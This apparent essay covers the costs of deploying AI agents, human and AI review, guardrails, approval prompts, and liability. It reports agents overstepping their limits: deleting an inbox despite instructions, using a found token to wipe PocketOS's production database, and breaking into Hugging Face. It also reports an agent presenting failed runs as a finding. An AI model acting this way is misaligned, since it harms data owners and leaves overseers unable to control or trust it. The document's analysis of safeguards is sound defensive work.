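At a harm of 0.3, the 78% matters less than it seems to, because reviewing nothing costs only 3% more. Underestimating the harm can cost much more. A deployer who believes the harm is 0.25 and reviews nothing will pay about a third more than necessary if the harm is actually 0.5. An error of that size is easy to make, since few companies know how often their agents fail.

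The model also assumes that every review catches the error and that the deployer picks actions to review at random. In practice, an airline would let its agent send flight times without review and hold large refunds for review. This approach should cost less than reviewing a random fifth of all actions.

### What agents return in practice

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether agents can do its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The results bear directly on p and R in the formula. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information that a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

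Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. They point out that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. Hong's November test, which included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same outcome.

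Some of the faults would have had serious consequences if missed. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader of its report would have had to examine the experiment's set-up to discover that the finding was false.

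On this evidence, the agents were producing drafts, so the formula has to change. If every output needs repair, using the agent saves money only when the run, the check and the repair together cost less than starting afresh. For the $50 task, that means the repair must cost less than $38. Drafts don't always meet this condition. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier attempt by Epoch researcher Anson Ho to automate his own job. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems of style and fact that Ho said he would "rather rewrite the post from scratch". The company would then have paid for the run and the check as well as the full cost of writing the article.

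The tests cover one small organisation, and a manager would normally give feedback instead of rejecting a first attempt. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect of AI to grow as more tasks reach this point. This fits the thresholds in the cost formula, where an agent can improve for a long time with little effect before a task becomes worth delegating.

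A larger test on paid freelance work gives similar results. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, worth a combined $144,000. Evaluators compare each AI result with one by a paid professional and count it as a success if a client would find it at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while the best agent at the benchmark's launch scored 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model and says the rise took eight months. Newer models may well do better.

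An agent that succeeds on only 15.8% of projects could still be worth using. The average project is worth $600, so if the client can recognise a good result and a bad one does no harm, trying an agent first is worthwhile as long as the run and the inspection together cost less than 15.8% of $600, or about $95. This assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which may not be true. The low success rate is acceptable here because the client sees the animation before using it, so an error wastes only the time spent looking.

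Evidence on profits is much less specific. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that the need for a person to find and fix each mistake may explain why AI's economic impact lags behind its test scores. This is plausible, but the McKinsey figure can't confirm it because the survey covers all uses of AI. Most US firms that use AI still use it only to help people with their tasks, so limited use could explain a small effect on profit equally well. A company may also save time without raising its profits, for instance if employees spend that time on other work.

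### Whether software tests make checking cheap

Programmers can object that the third premise doesn't apply to them, because automated tests check code in seconds. If a test run costs 10 cents and catches 90% of errors, and a missed error causes a $1,000 loss, the $50 task costs $9.35 instead of $19.25.

This is right for work with a clear specification that someone has already turned into tests, and it helps explain why coding agents have spread so quickly. But writing the tests also costs money. If a company spends $2,000 on tests, they add $2 to the cost of each change when it uses them for 1,000 changes, but $2,000 when it changes the program only once.

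Tests also catch only the errors that their writers thought to test for. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, the tests passed but the work went to the wrong repository. The software in GPT-6 Astra's faulty pilot experiment ran and produced results, but the mistake was in the interpretation. In Epoch's October test, models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement. Agents therefore tend to be most accurate on work that is already the cheapest to check, and a company can't assume that its savings in software will carry over to planning or design.

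### Whether AI reviewers can replace human ones

A second AI could check every output for a fraction of a person's wage, but the benefit depends on the share of errors it catches. The next table uses the two catch rates that Yang and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra on coding reports, 60% with a simple request and 87% with a claim-by-claim comparison. It assumes that an AI review costs $1 and that the catch rates are the same for the $50 task.

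| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Cost at a $1,000 loss | Cost at a $20,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, $10 | 90% | $19.25 | $114.25 |
| AI, $1 | 60% | $24.50 | $404.50 |
| AI, $1 | 87% | $11.68 | $135.18 |

The better AI reviewer is cheaper overall than the person when an error costs $1,000, but not when it costs $20,000, because the reviewer misses three more of every hundred errors and the added losses then outweigh the $9 it saves. The weaker reviewer costs more overall than the person at both levels. A deployer would have to measure how many errors a reviewer catches in the deployer's own work to know which kind it had. The reviewer also needs evidence to check against, or it may accept a confident closing message, as Advani's AI judges tended to do.

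The figures leave out the cost of false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and a person redoes them all, the average cost per task rises by $2.38. Having a person check the rejected outputs before redoing any would reduce this cost.

A company might have both an AI and a person review an agent's work, but they may miss the same errors. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and a person who knows that the AI has approved the work may check it less carefully.

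### Whether cheap retries solve the problem

The price of AI is also falling, by thirteenfold a year according to Epoch AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so fast at a given level of performance. If a run costs almost nothing, a deployer could have the agent try a task many times and keep the best result.

Running an agent repeatedly suits programming tasks with good tests, but not bookings or refunds, where a failed attempt does damage. Repeated runs can also help without tests, because a person can check only the tasks on which the agent's answers disagree. This method misses any error the agent makes every time.

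Without an automatic way to choose among attempts, a person has to review each one, and review is the most expensive part of the work. Five attempts at the $50 task cost $10 to run, but reviewing all five at $10 each costs $50, as much as doing the task by hand.

Falling agent prices also don't reduce the cost of checking or of errors. If the agent in the example became free, a checked task would still cost $17.25 at a $1,000 loss, a saving of about 10%. The thirteenfold fall in price is for a fixed level of performance, so a deployer who always uses the newest model doesn't get the full benefit. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found Fable 5.2 clever but expensive, and say that many tasks already don't justify its price. A deployer can pay for a more expensive model that errs less often or a cheaper one that needs more checking. At a $1,000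 loss with a $10 check, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% is worth $5.80 per task, so the more accurate model is a poor purchase if it adds more than that to the price of each task.

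## Guardrails that prevent, limit or reverse errors

More accurate models and closer checking reduce the number of errors that get through. A deployer can also limit the damage from the remaining errors by restricting what the agent can do and keeping a way to undo its actions. A *guardrail* is any measure outside the model that prevents, limits, catches or reverses a harmful action.

### Instructions and enforced limits

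The simplest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do, but it may not comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing in the software blocked the deletions. If the agent had been allowed to read email but not delete it, the deletions would have failed regardless of the model's output.

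Instructions greatly reduce policy violations but do not eliminate them. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes built around a possible policy violation. The agent made forbidden calls in more than 98% of episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 13 to 15% when the policy was in its prompt.

Better models also follow rules more often. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of customer-service runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. But they argue that a company that could not survive one leaked patient database needs to know that certain actions are impossible, which it cannot learn from an average. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the same reasoning to the size of the damage, since an agent's credentials, file permissions and network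 connections determine how much one mistake can destroy, and a warning in the prompt removes none of them. Pan and colleagues, the reliability engineers, suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's while restricting its authority like that of untrusted software.

Software can enforce only rules that someone can state precisely. One benchmark includes the rule "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", which no program can check without a definition of "unsafe". Hong, She and colleagues reviewed the rules of three benchmarks with more specific policies and judged that code could enforce 74% of the rules, nearly all of those with simple checks. The rest depend on the judgement of the model or a person.

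### Preventing harmful actions

The most direct way to prevent errors is to narrow an agent's permissions. Jarmak recommends that agents have read-only access by default and get permission to change something only for one named purpose, on one target and for a short time. An agent investigating a failed software release could then read the logs and settings but not undo the release itself. It would propose the change, naming the service and the version to restore, and a person or a separate program would grant a permission that expires after that one operation.

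This protects against both mistakes and overreach, but it causes some delay and requires somebody's attention. Permissions can also be too narrow. One organisation that Jarmak cites found that its agents made poor decisions because they could see only part of the situation. Letting an agent read more than it can change avoids most of this problem, though an agent that can read confidential data can also disclose it.

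Narrow permissions fail when an agent can bypass them. An agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to take on an administrator's role or find a stored password that gives it that power. Some services also offer only broad permissions, so any program allowed to read data is also allowed to delete it. Operators can test the limits by attempting the forbidden action with the agent's own credentials to see whether the system refuses, then checking that the permitted action still works.

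Separate credentials for test and live systems guard against an agent mistaking live data for test data. If the live system rejects the test credential, the mistake does no harm. The company has to maintain two sets of credentials and a realistic test copy, and the protection disappears once someone leaves a live credential in a file the agent can open.

A third preventive measure is a rule-based check on each tool call. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four such checks to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Before the agent could cancel a reservation, for example, a short program looked up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether any part of the trip had been flown. If the cancellation was against policy, the program blocked the call and returned the reason to the agent. The checks targeted silent failures, in which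 the database ends up wrong but no tool reports an error. These had accounted for 78% of failed runs with GPT-4o mini.

| Agent | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 250 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 750 further runs | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 250 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points, and nobody has repeated that test. The cancellation check produced nearly all the benefit of the four checks, and all 161 of its rejections were correct. Only 5% of another check's rejections were correct. A deployer who measured only the overall improvement would have missed this and kept the inaccurate check.

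### Whether guardrails reduce task success

Guardrails helped agents do useful work in the airline tests, contrary to the common objection that they prevent it. A forbidden cancellation already counted as a failure, so blocking it gave the agent a chance to do something else. Hong, She and colleagues report a similar result on all three of their benchmarks. Checks in code eliminated violations of the rules they covered, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. When those rules were only in the prompt, agents had broken them in 20 to 78% of tasks.

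Checks can also make an agent more consistent. *NOMOS* (2026) is a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. On the airline tasks, it raised the ratio of five successes in a row to single successes from 0.51 to 0.67.

The objection is stronger on other tasks. On the retail tasks, the success rate fell under *NOMOS*, and *LEANGUARD* (2026), a similar system, also lost its successes there. Reddy and colleagues found little benefit in retail because the shop's own software already refuses most forbidden changes, which makes an extra check mostly redundant. On another benchmark, where legitimate work can look identical to forbidden actions, *NOMOS* reduced useful work by up to 76 percentage points. A company should therefore expect a check to be worthwhile where the rule is exact and the tool does not already enforce it, and should measure completed tasks as well as blocked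 errors.

### Limiting the damage

Other guardrails let the agent err but restrict how far the error goes.

| Guardrail | How it works | What it costs | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The payment system refuses anything above a set total | Legitimate payments stop on an unusually busy day | Many wrong payments fit under the cap |
| Rate limit | The system accepts only so many actions an hour | Large jobs take longer | One action may do all the harm |
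| Sandbox | The agent works in an isolated copy, and changes go live only after checks | Someone has to set up each new tool, and some work needs outside access | A gap in the set-up, or an error that passes the checks |
| Staged release | Employees or a few customers use the agent first | Most users wait for the benefit | Rare errors may not appear in the trial |

Suppose an airline's agent issues 500 refunds of $40 a day, and a changed data format makes it pay $400 each. If nobody notices for three days, the airline overpays $540,000. A daily cap of $30,000 would allow only 75 of the wrong refunds a day and limit the loss to $81,000. It would also stop the agent on the first morning, which would alert the staff. But the same cap would leave passengers waiting for their money after a storm that cancelled hundreds of flights.

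Sandboxes give strong protection but take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the approval system in its coding agent, notes that each new capability must be configured and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

In a staged release, it is hard to know when an agent is ready for the next stage. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends setting minimum scores for each dimension of reliability before an agent leaves the sandbox. It also recommends retesting the agent at regular intervals, because frequent model updates can change its reliability. Even so, a trial of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 10,000 requests.

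Jarmak advises widening an agent's authority one type of action at a time, since hundreds of successful program restarts are no evidence that the agent can safely replace passwords. The agent's record has to include reviewers' corrections as well as their approvals. If a reviewer fixes the target of every database command before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent chose the wrong target every time. Jarmak would permanently require human approval for actions where an error would be irreversible and widespread, however good the agent's record.

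### Reversing errors

An undo works only if somebody prepared for it before the error. A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system at one moment, which the owner can restore later. Delayed deletion hides data immediately but destroys it only after a day or two. For actions in the outside world, software can run a *compensating action*, such as a refund that offsets a charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that plan these actions in advance and run them in reverse order when a job fails. It also describes a system with a separate "undo agent" that keeps a list of everything done so far.

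In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility. Their draft ratings disagreed with the labels supplied with the tools for about a quarter of those they could compare, so a deployer can't rely on those labels. In their experiments with files and databases, recovery depended on what had been saved beforehand and what had changed since. For example, if an airline restored a wrongly cancelled reservation by returning the whole database to last night's snapshot, it would erase every booking made since then.

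Backups don't help if the agent can destroy them along with the original data. Jarmak recommends that no credential available to the agent be able to delete or overwrite a backup, or shorten how long the company keeps it. The agent can still check when the last backup ran. This setup requires extra storage and a separate administrator account.

Few agents have good ways to undo their work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and keep a memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it reviewed. Even fewer can undo outside effects such as payments or deletions. Princeton University considers undo mechanisms especially important when agents act on their own.

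### Where the PocketOS chain could have broken

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The agent had encountered a credential mismatch in the test environment, decided to delete a storage volume, and found a token in an unrelated file. The hosting company, Railway, accepted the token without asking for confirmation, and PocketOS lost access to its live data and the backups stored with it.

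| Link in the chain | Guardrail that could have broken it |
|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a fix | Review of destructive actions before they run |
| It found a token in another file | A sandbox holding only the files for the task |
| The token could delete storage | A token that could only manage web domains |
| The token worked on live data | Separate credentials for test and live systems |
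| The deletion took effect at once | A 48-hour delay, which Railway has since added |
| The backups went with the volume | Backups that the token could not reach |

The narrow token would probably have been the least disruptive of these guardrails, because PocketOS needed the token only for web domains and the restriction would not have slowed anyone's work. A rate limit would not have helped, because the agent sent a single command. Separate backups would not have prevented the deletion, but they would have let PocketOS start restoring its data immediately instead of waiting to hear whether the data still existed.

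Only the first guardrail in the table depends on a person or program recognising a dangerous command. The others would have worked even if nobody had foreseen that an agent might delete a volume to fix a login problem.

### How closely people read what they approve

Most coding agents can ask for permission before they run a command, and many deployers treat this as their main protection. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of these, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, but 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share who did so varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords or sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

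Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some of its actions without close review, only slightly less than the 67% of other developers who did. Code review can't make up for this, since a deleted database leaves no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, though people seldom exaggerate their carelessness in surveys.

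Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

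The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it supported a change to its product. But the decline over a session fits what researchers have long found with other repeated warnings, and a difference between testers and real users would not explain it.

Poorly designed approval prompts can let errors through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had allowed the agent to take any action without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information to decide. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, concludes that repeated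 approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

An approval step can also fail because it isn't connected to the actions it is meant to control. Jarmak audited her own approval queue and found that scripts could bypass it when some components were missing. Another of her safeguards stopped working when a program it needed was not installed. In both cases, a person appeared to control actions that could go ahead regardless.

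### Automated approval

Many users respond to constant permission prompts by switching them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

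Product makers sort actions by risk. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit project files without approval, because version control can undo the edits. A second AI model reviews every other action before it runs. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass decides whether to block it. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over.

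The reviewer is meant to catch accidental failures as well as attacks. In one example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer should block this, because the job might belong to somebody else. It should also block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching files for other credentials, as the PocketOS agent did.

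In an early evaluation, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history.

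In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The testers caught six of the 116 that it allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August and announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

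Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. The comparison is also with typical users, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

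### Whether constant approval defeats the purpose

Many developers object to approval prompts because an agent that stops for permission at every step saves little work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) points out that users of the original settings could not start a large task and walk away. Waiting for the user to respond causes more delay than the time spent reading prompts. In an experiment by Yan, people took about eight seconds per prompt, so a hundred prompts would take only about 13 minutes. But an agent that needs an answer every few minutes makes no progress while its user is in a meeting.

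The objection is sound when people must approve every action, but much weaker when they approve only a few important ones. Anthropic found that users who reject only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people read a proposal when the decision matters to them. Jarmak therefore suggests asking for approval of a whole operation, such as updating one service to one version, and asking separately about deletions and password changes.

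Approving a plan offers limited protection because agents often overreach when something blocks the plan. A user who had approved a routine task in PocketOS's test environment would have had no warning of the deletion that followed. Plan approval therefore works best when combined with an enforced limit on what the agent can do if the plan fails.

Users differ on when to check an agent's work step by step. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code but goes back to checking each step when the work affects other teams.

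### How deployers limit agents in practice

Companies that run agents in production have mostly relied on tight limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or in pilot trials and interviewed 20 teams. Among the systems whose builders reported a figure, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The only team that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox.

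The interviewed teams also limited what an error could affect. One agent that investigates faults in live systems can only write a report for engineers, who make any change themselves. Others work through a layer of software that hides the live system's details, or have the same access rights as the employee they assist. Several teams released their agents to their own staff first, because errors had less serious consequences there and experts were close by. Some had a second model score each answer, sent the doubtful ones to experts, and checked a random sample of the rest.

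Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that these teams deliberately gave up capability to gain control. Their 2025 survey drew heavily on their own professional networks, and the proportions may have changed since then as models improved. The survey helps explain how agents with mediocre reliability scores could be useful at work, since errors have little room to compound in a five-step task that ends with human review.

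More recent deployments let agents act freely within set limits. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets agents edit files in the user's project without asking. By default, they need confirmation to write anywhere else or to submit a computing job. One reason is that an agent able to edit its own settings could change its permissions.

Monitoring is less common, with only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues keeping or auditing a log of their agents' actions. Without a log, nobody can work out afterwards what needs undoing. A log can also reveal a wrong refund that recurs every day, though it can't stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the developers who answered wanted to be able to limit, observe or reverse the agents' actions.

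### What an individual can do

People who use agents for email, shopping and travel usually have nobody to set permissions for them. Yan's experiment tested what happens when they set their own. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry went through a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group had an AI reviewer that referred only some actions to them. A third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

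| Design | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer refers some actions | 54% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 40% | 11 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. In the group with an AI reviewer, the reviewer had referred all seven failures to the user, who approved them. Some participants may have liked the extra help, since additions such as a $12 insurance policy were minor and the stakes were imaginary. But all three groups felt similarly in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much protection a person has.

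"Never" was the only rule that blocked anything without a further decision. Even that depends on how the product enforces it. When Yan had a language model sort 120 real tools into such categories, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. An agent that lacks access altogether is safer, and a person can arrange much of this without technical help:

- Connect only the accounts that the task needs, and disconnect them afterwards.
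- Where the service offers the choice, let the agent read and draft email but not send or delete it.
- Give it a folder with copies of the relevant files, and keep passwords out of that folder.
- For purchases, use a prepaid card or one with a low limit.
- Keep a backup on a drive that is normally unplugged, or in an account the agent can't open, and try restoring a file from it.

Many consumer services offer only one permission that covers reading, sending and deleting. In that case, a user can forward the few relevant messages to a separate account and connect the agent to only that account.

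## Who pays when an agent causes a loss

A user who can't restrict an agent's permissions may still want to know who will pay for its mistakes. The answer also affects how often agents make mistakes, because companies work harder to prevent errors they have to pay for than errors that cost only their customers. Courts have decided very few cases about agents, so contracts still determine who bears most losses.

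### Who can prevent which errors

Many lawyers and economists think a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. With agents, several parties control different parts of the system.

| Party | What it controls | What it can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, testing and updates of the model | What access each deployer gives the agent |
| Toolmaker (sometimes also the developer) | The scaffold, default settings and approval prompts | The deployer's data and the value at stake |
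| Infrastructure provider | Which commands its systems accept, deletion delays, backups | Why the agent sent a command |
| Deployer | The task, permissions, spending caps and human review | The model and most of the scaffold |
| Customer | The wording of the request | Nearly everything else |

In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's model produced the command, Cursor's software let it run, Railway's system carried it out without a delay, and PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file. Any of the four companies might have prevented the loss. If the whole cost falls on one of them, the other three have less reason to fix their part.

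### A wrong refund and an unwanted purchase

If an airline's agent refunds a passenger $400 instead of $40, the airline immediately loses $360. Many legal systems let someone who pays by mistake claim the money back, but pursuing a passenger for $360 takes staff time and loses goodwill. The payment company processed the refund as submitted, so the airline can claim little from it.

The airline could also claim against the company that sold it the agent, but standard contracts limit what it can recover. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms for business customers capped most claims at the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and excluded lost profits. If a changed data format made the agent overpay by $540,000, and the airline had paid $60,000 in fees that year, it would bear at least $480,000 itself. To recover the $60,000, it would have to show that the seller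 had broken the contract, which is hard when the seller never promised error-free work.

Suppose a shopper tells a personal agent to buy a printer for under $150, and it buys one for $450. The shop received a valid order, so the easiest remedy is to return the printer, perhaps at the shopper's expense. In the European Union, a shopper can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery. This right doesn't cover plane tickets or hotel rooms booked for a fixed date.

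The shopper could dispute the payment with the bank, but the bank has no record of the $150 limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that bankers at a November conference discussed how a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The rules on unauthorised payments also assume that a person made the payment. Under US rules on debit cards, consumers who give someone else their card are generally liable for what that person spends until they tell the bank to stop allowing it. It is unclear how this applies to software, and Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) describes the legal protections as "murky".

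That leaves the agent's developer, whose terms may cap its liability. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 capped its liability to a consumer at $100 or what the consumer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 also had the $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap is $240 under OpenAI's terms and $120 under Anthropic's. Companies revise these terms often, so the current caps may differ, and some countries' consumer laws override them. But under ordinary terms, the airline bears the loss from the refund, and the shopper bears the loss from the printer unless the shop takes it back.

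### What courts have decided

The best-known decision concerns a chatbot that only gave information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to another page of the website, which the reply linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, applied within a week of booking, and did not get the discount.

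In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website". He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

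The decision is narrower than the principle Princeton University's researchers cite it for, that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. Small-claims rulings do not bind other courts, and Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline had not taken reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to submit them, so Rivers never decided whether well-drafted terms would have protected it.

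The case also shows that such claims give companies only a weak incentive to fix their chatbots. Moffatt had to argue the case without a lawyer and waited about 15 months from the flights to the decision. If a chatbot misleads 100 customers, who lose $650 each, and only ten pursue their claims and win, the airline pays $6,500 in damages for $65,000 of losses. It would have little financial reason to spend $20,000 on a fix, apart from the risk to its reputation.

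Inconsistent agents create another legal risk. In an example from Princeton University, an airline's AI agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. A customer who was refused could cite the approvals as evidence that the airline was not applying its own policy.

The leading US decision on agents that act is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, from August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the Amazon store, and sued under the federal anti-hacking law when the assistant used the store anyway. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals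 court for the western states, therefore held that Amazon was unlikely to win, since the user was the one accessing its computers, and lifted a lower court's order against Perplexity.

In both cases, the judges treated the AI system as a tool of whoever deployed it, the airline in one and the shopper in the other. That suggests the deployer would pay for a loss. But the Ninth Circuit was interpreting the word "whoever" in a criminal statute and did not decide who pays for an agent's mistake. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." According to the law firm ZwillGen, the court also noted "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for agents.

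The result could differ for an agent that contacts websites directly from its developer's servers. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service, and contract claims can be expensive. Ropes & Gray cite a data-scraping company that defeated LinkedIn on the anti-hacking law but later agreed to a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The Perplexity case is unfinished, and FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear it.

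### Lawsuits against developers

A contract can't limit the claims of people who never agreed to it. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face was not using them and had not agreed to any cap on damages from their use. It still had to deal with the damage first. The hacked company "pays for the cleanup", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

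California sued OpenAI over the break-in and similar incidents on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also argues that outsiders should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

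OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also said that every major AI developer has the same problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant found responsible. The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 between them if it counted each of 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million people who received a misleading assurance.

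Even a complete victory might not reimburse Hugging Face. The penalties would go to the government, and California courts have generally limited repayment under this law to money that the defendant took from the victim. That doesn't include clean-up costs, so Hugging Face would probably need to bring its own claim to recover them.

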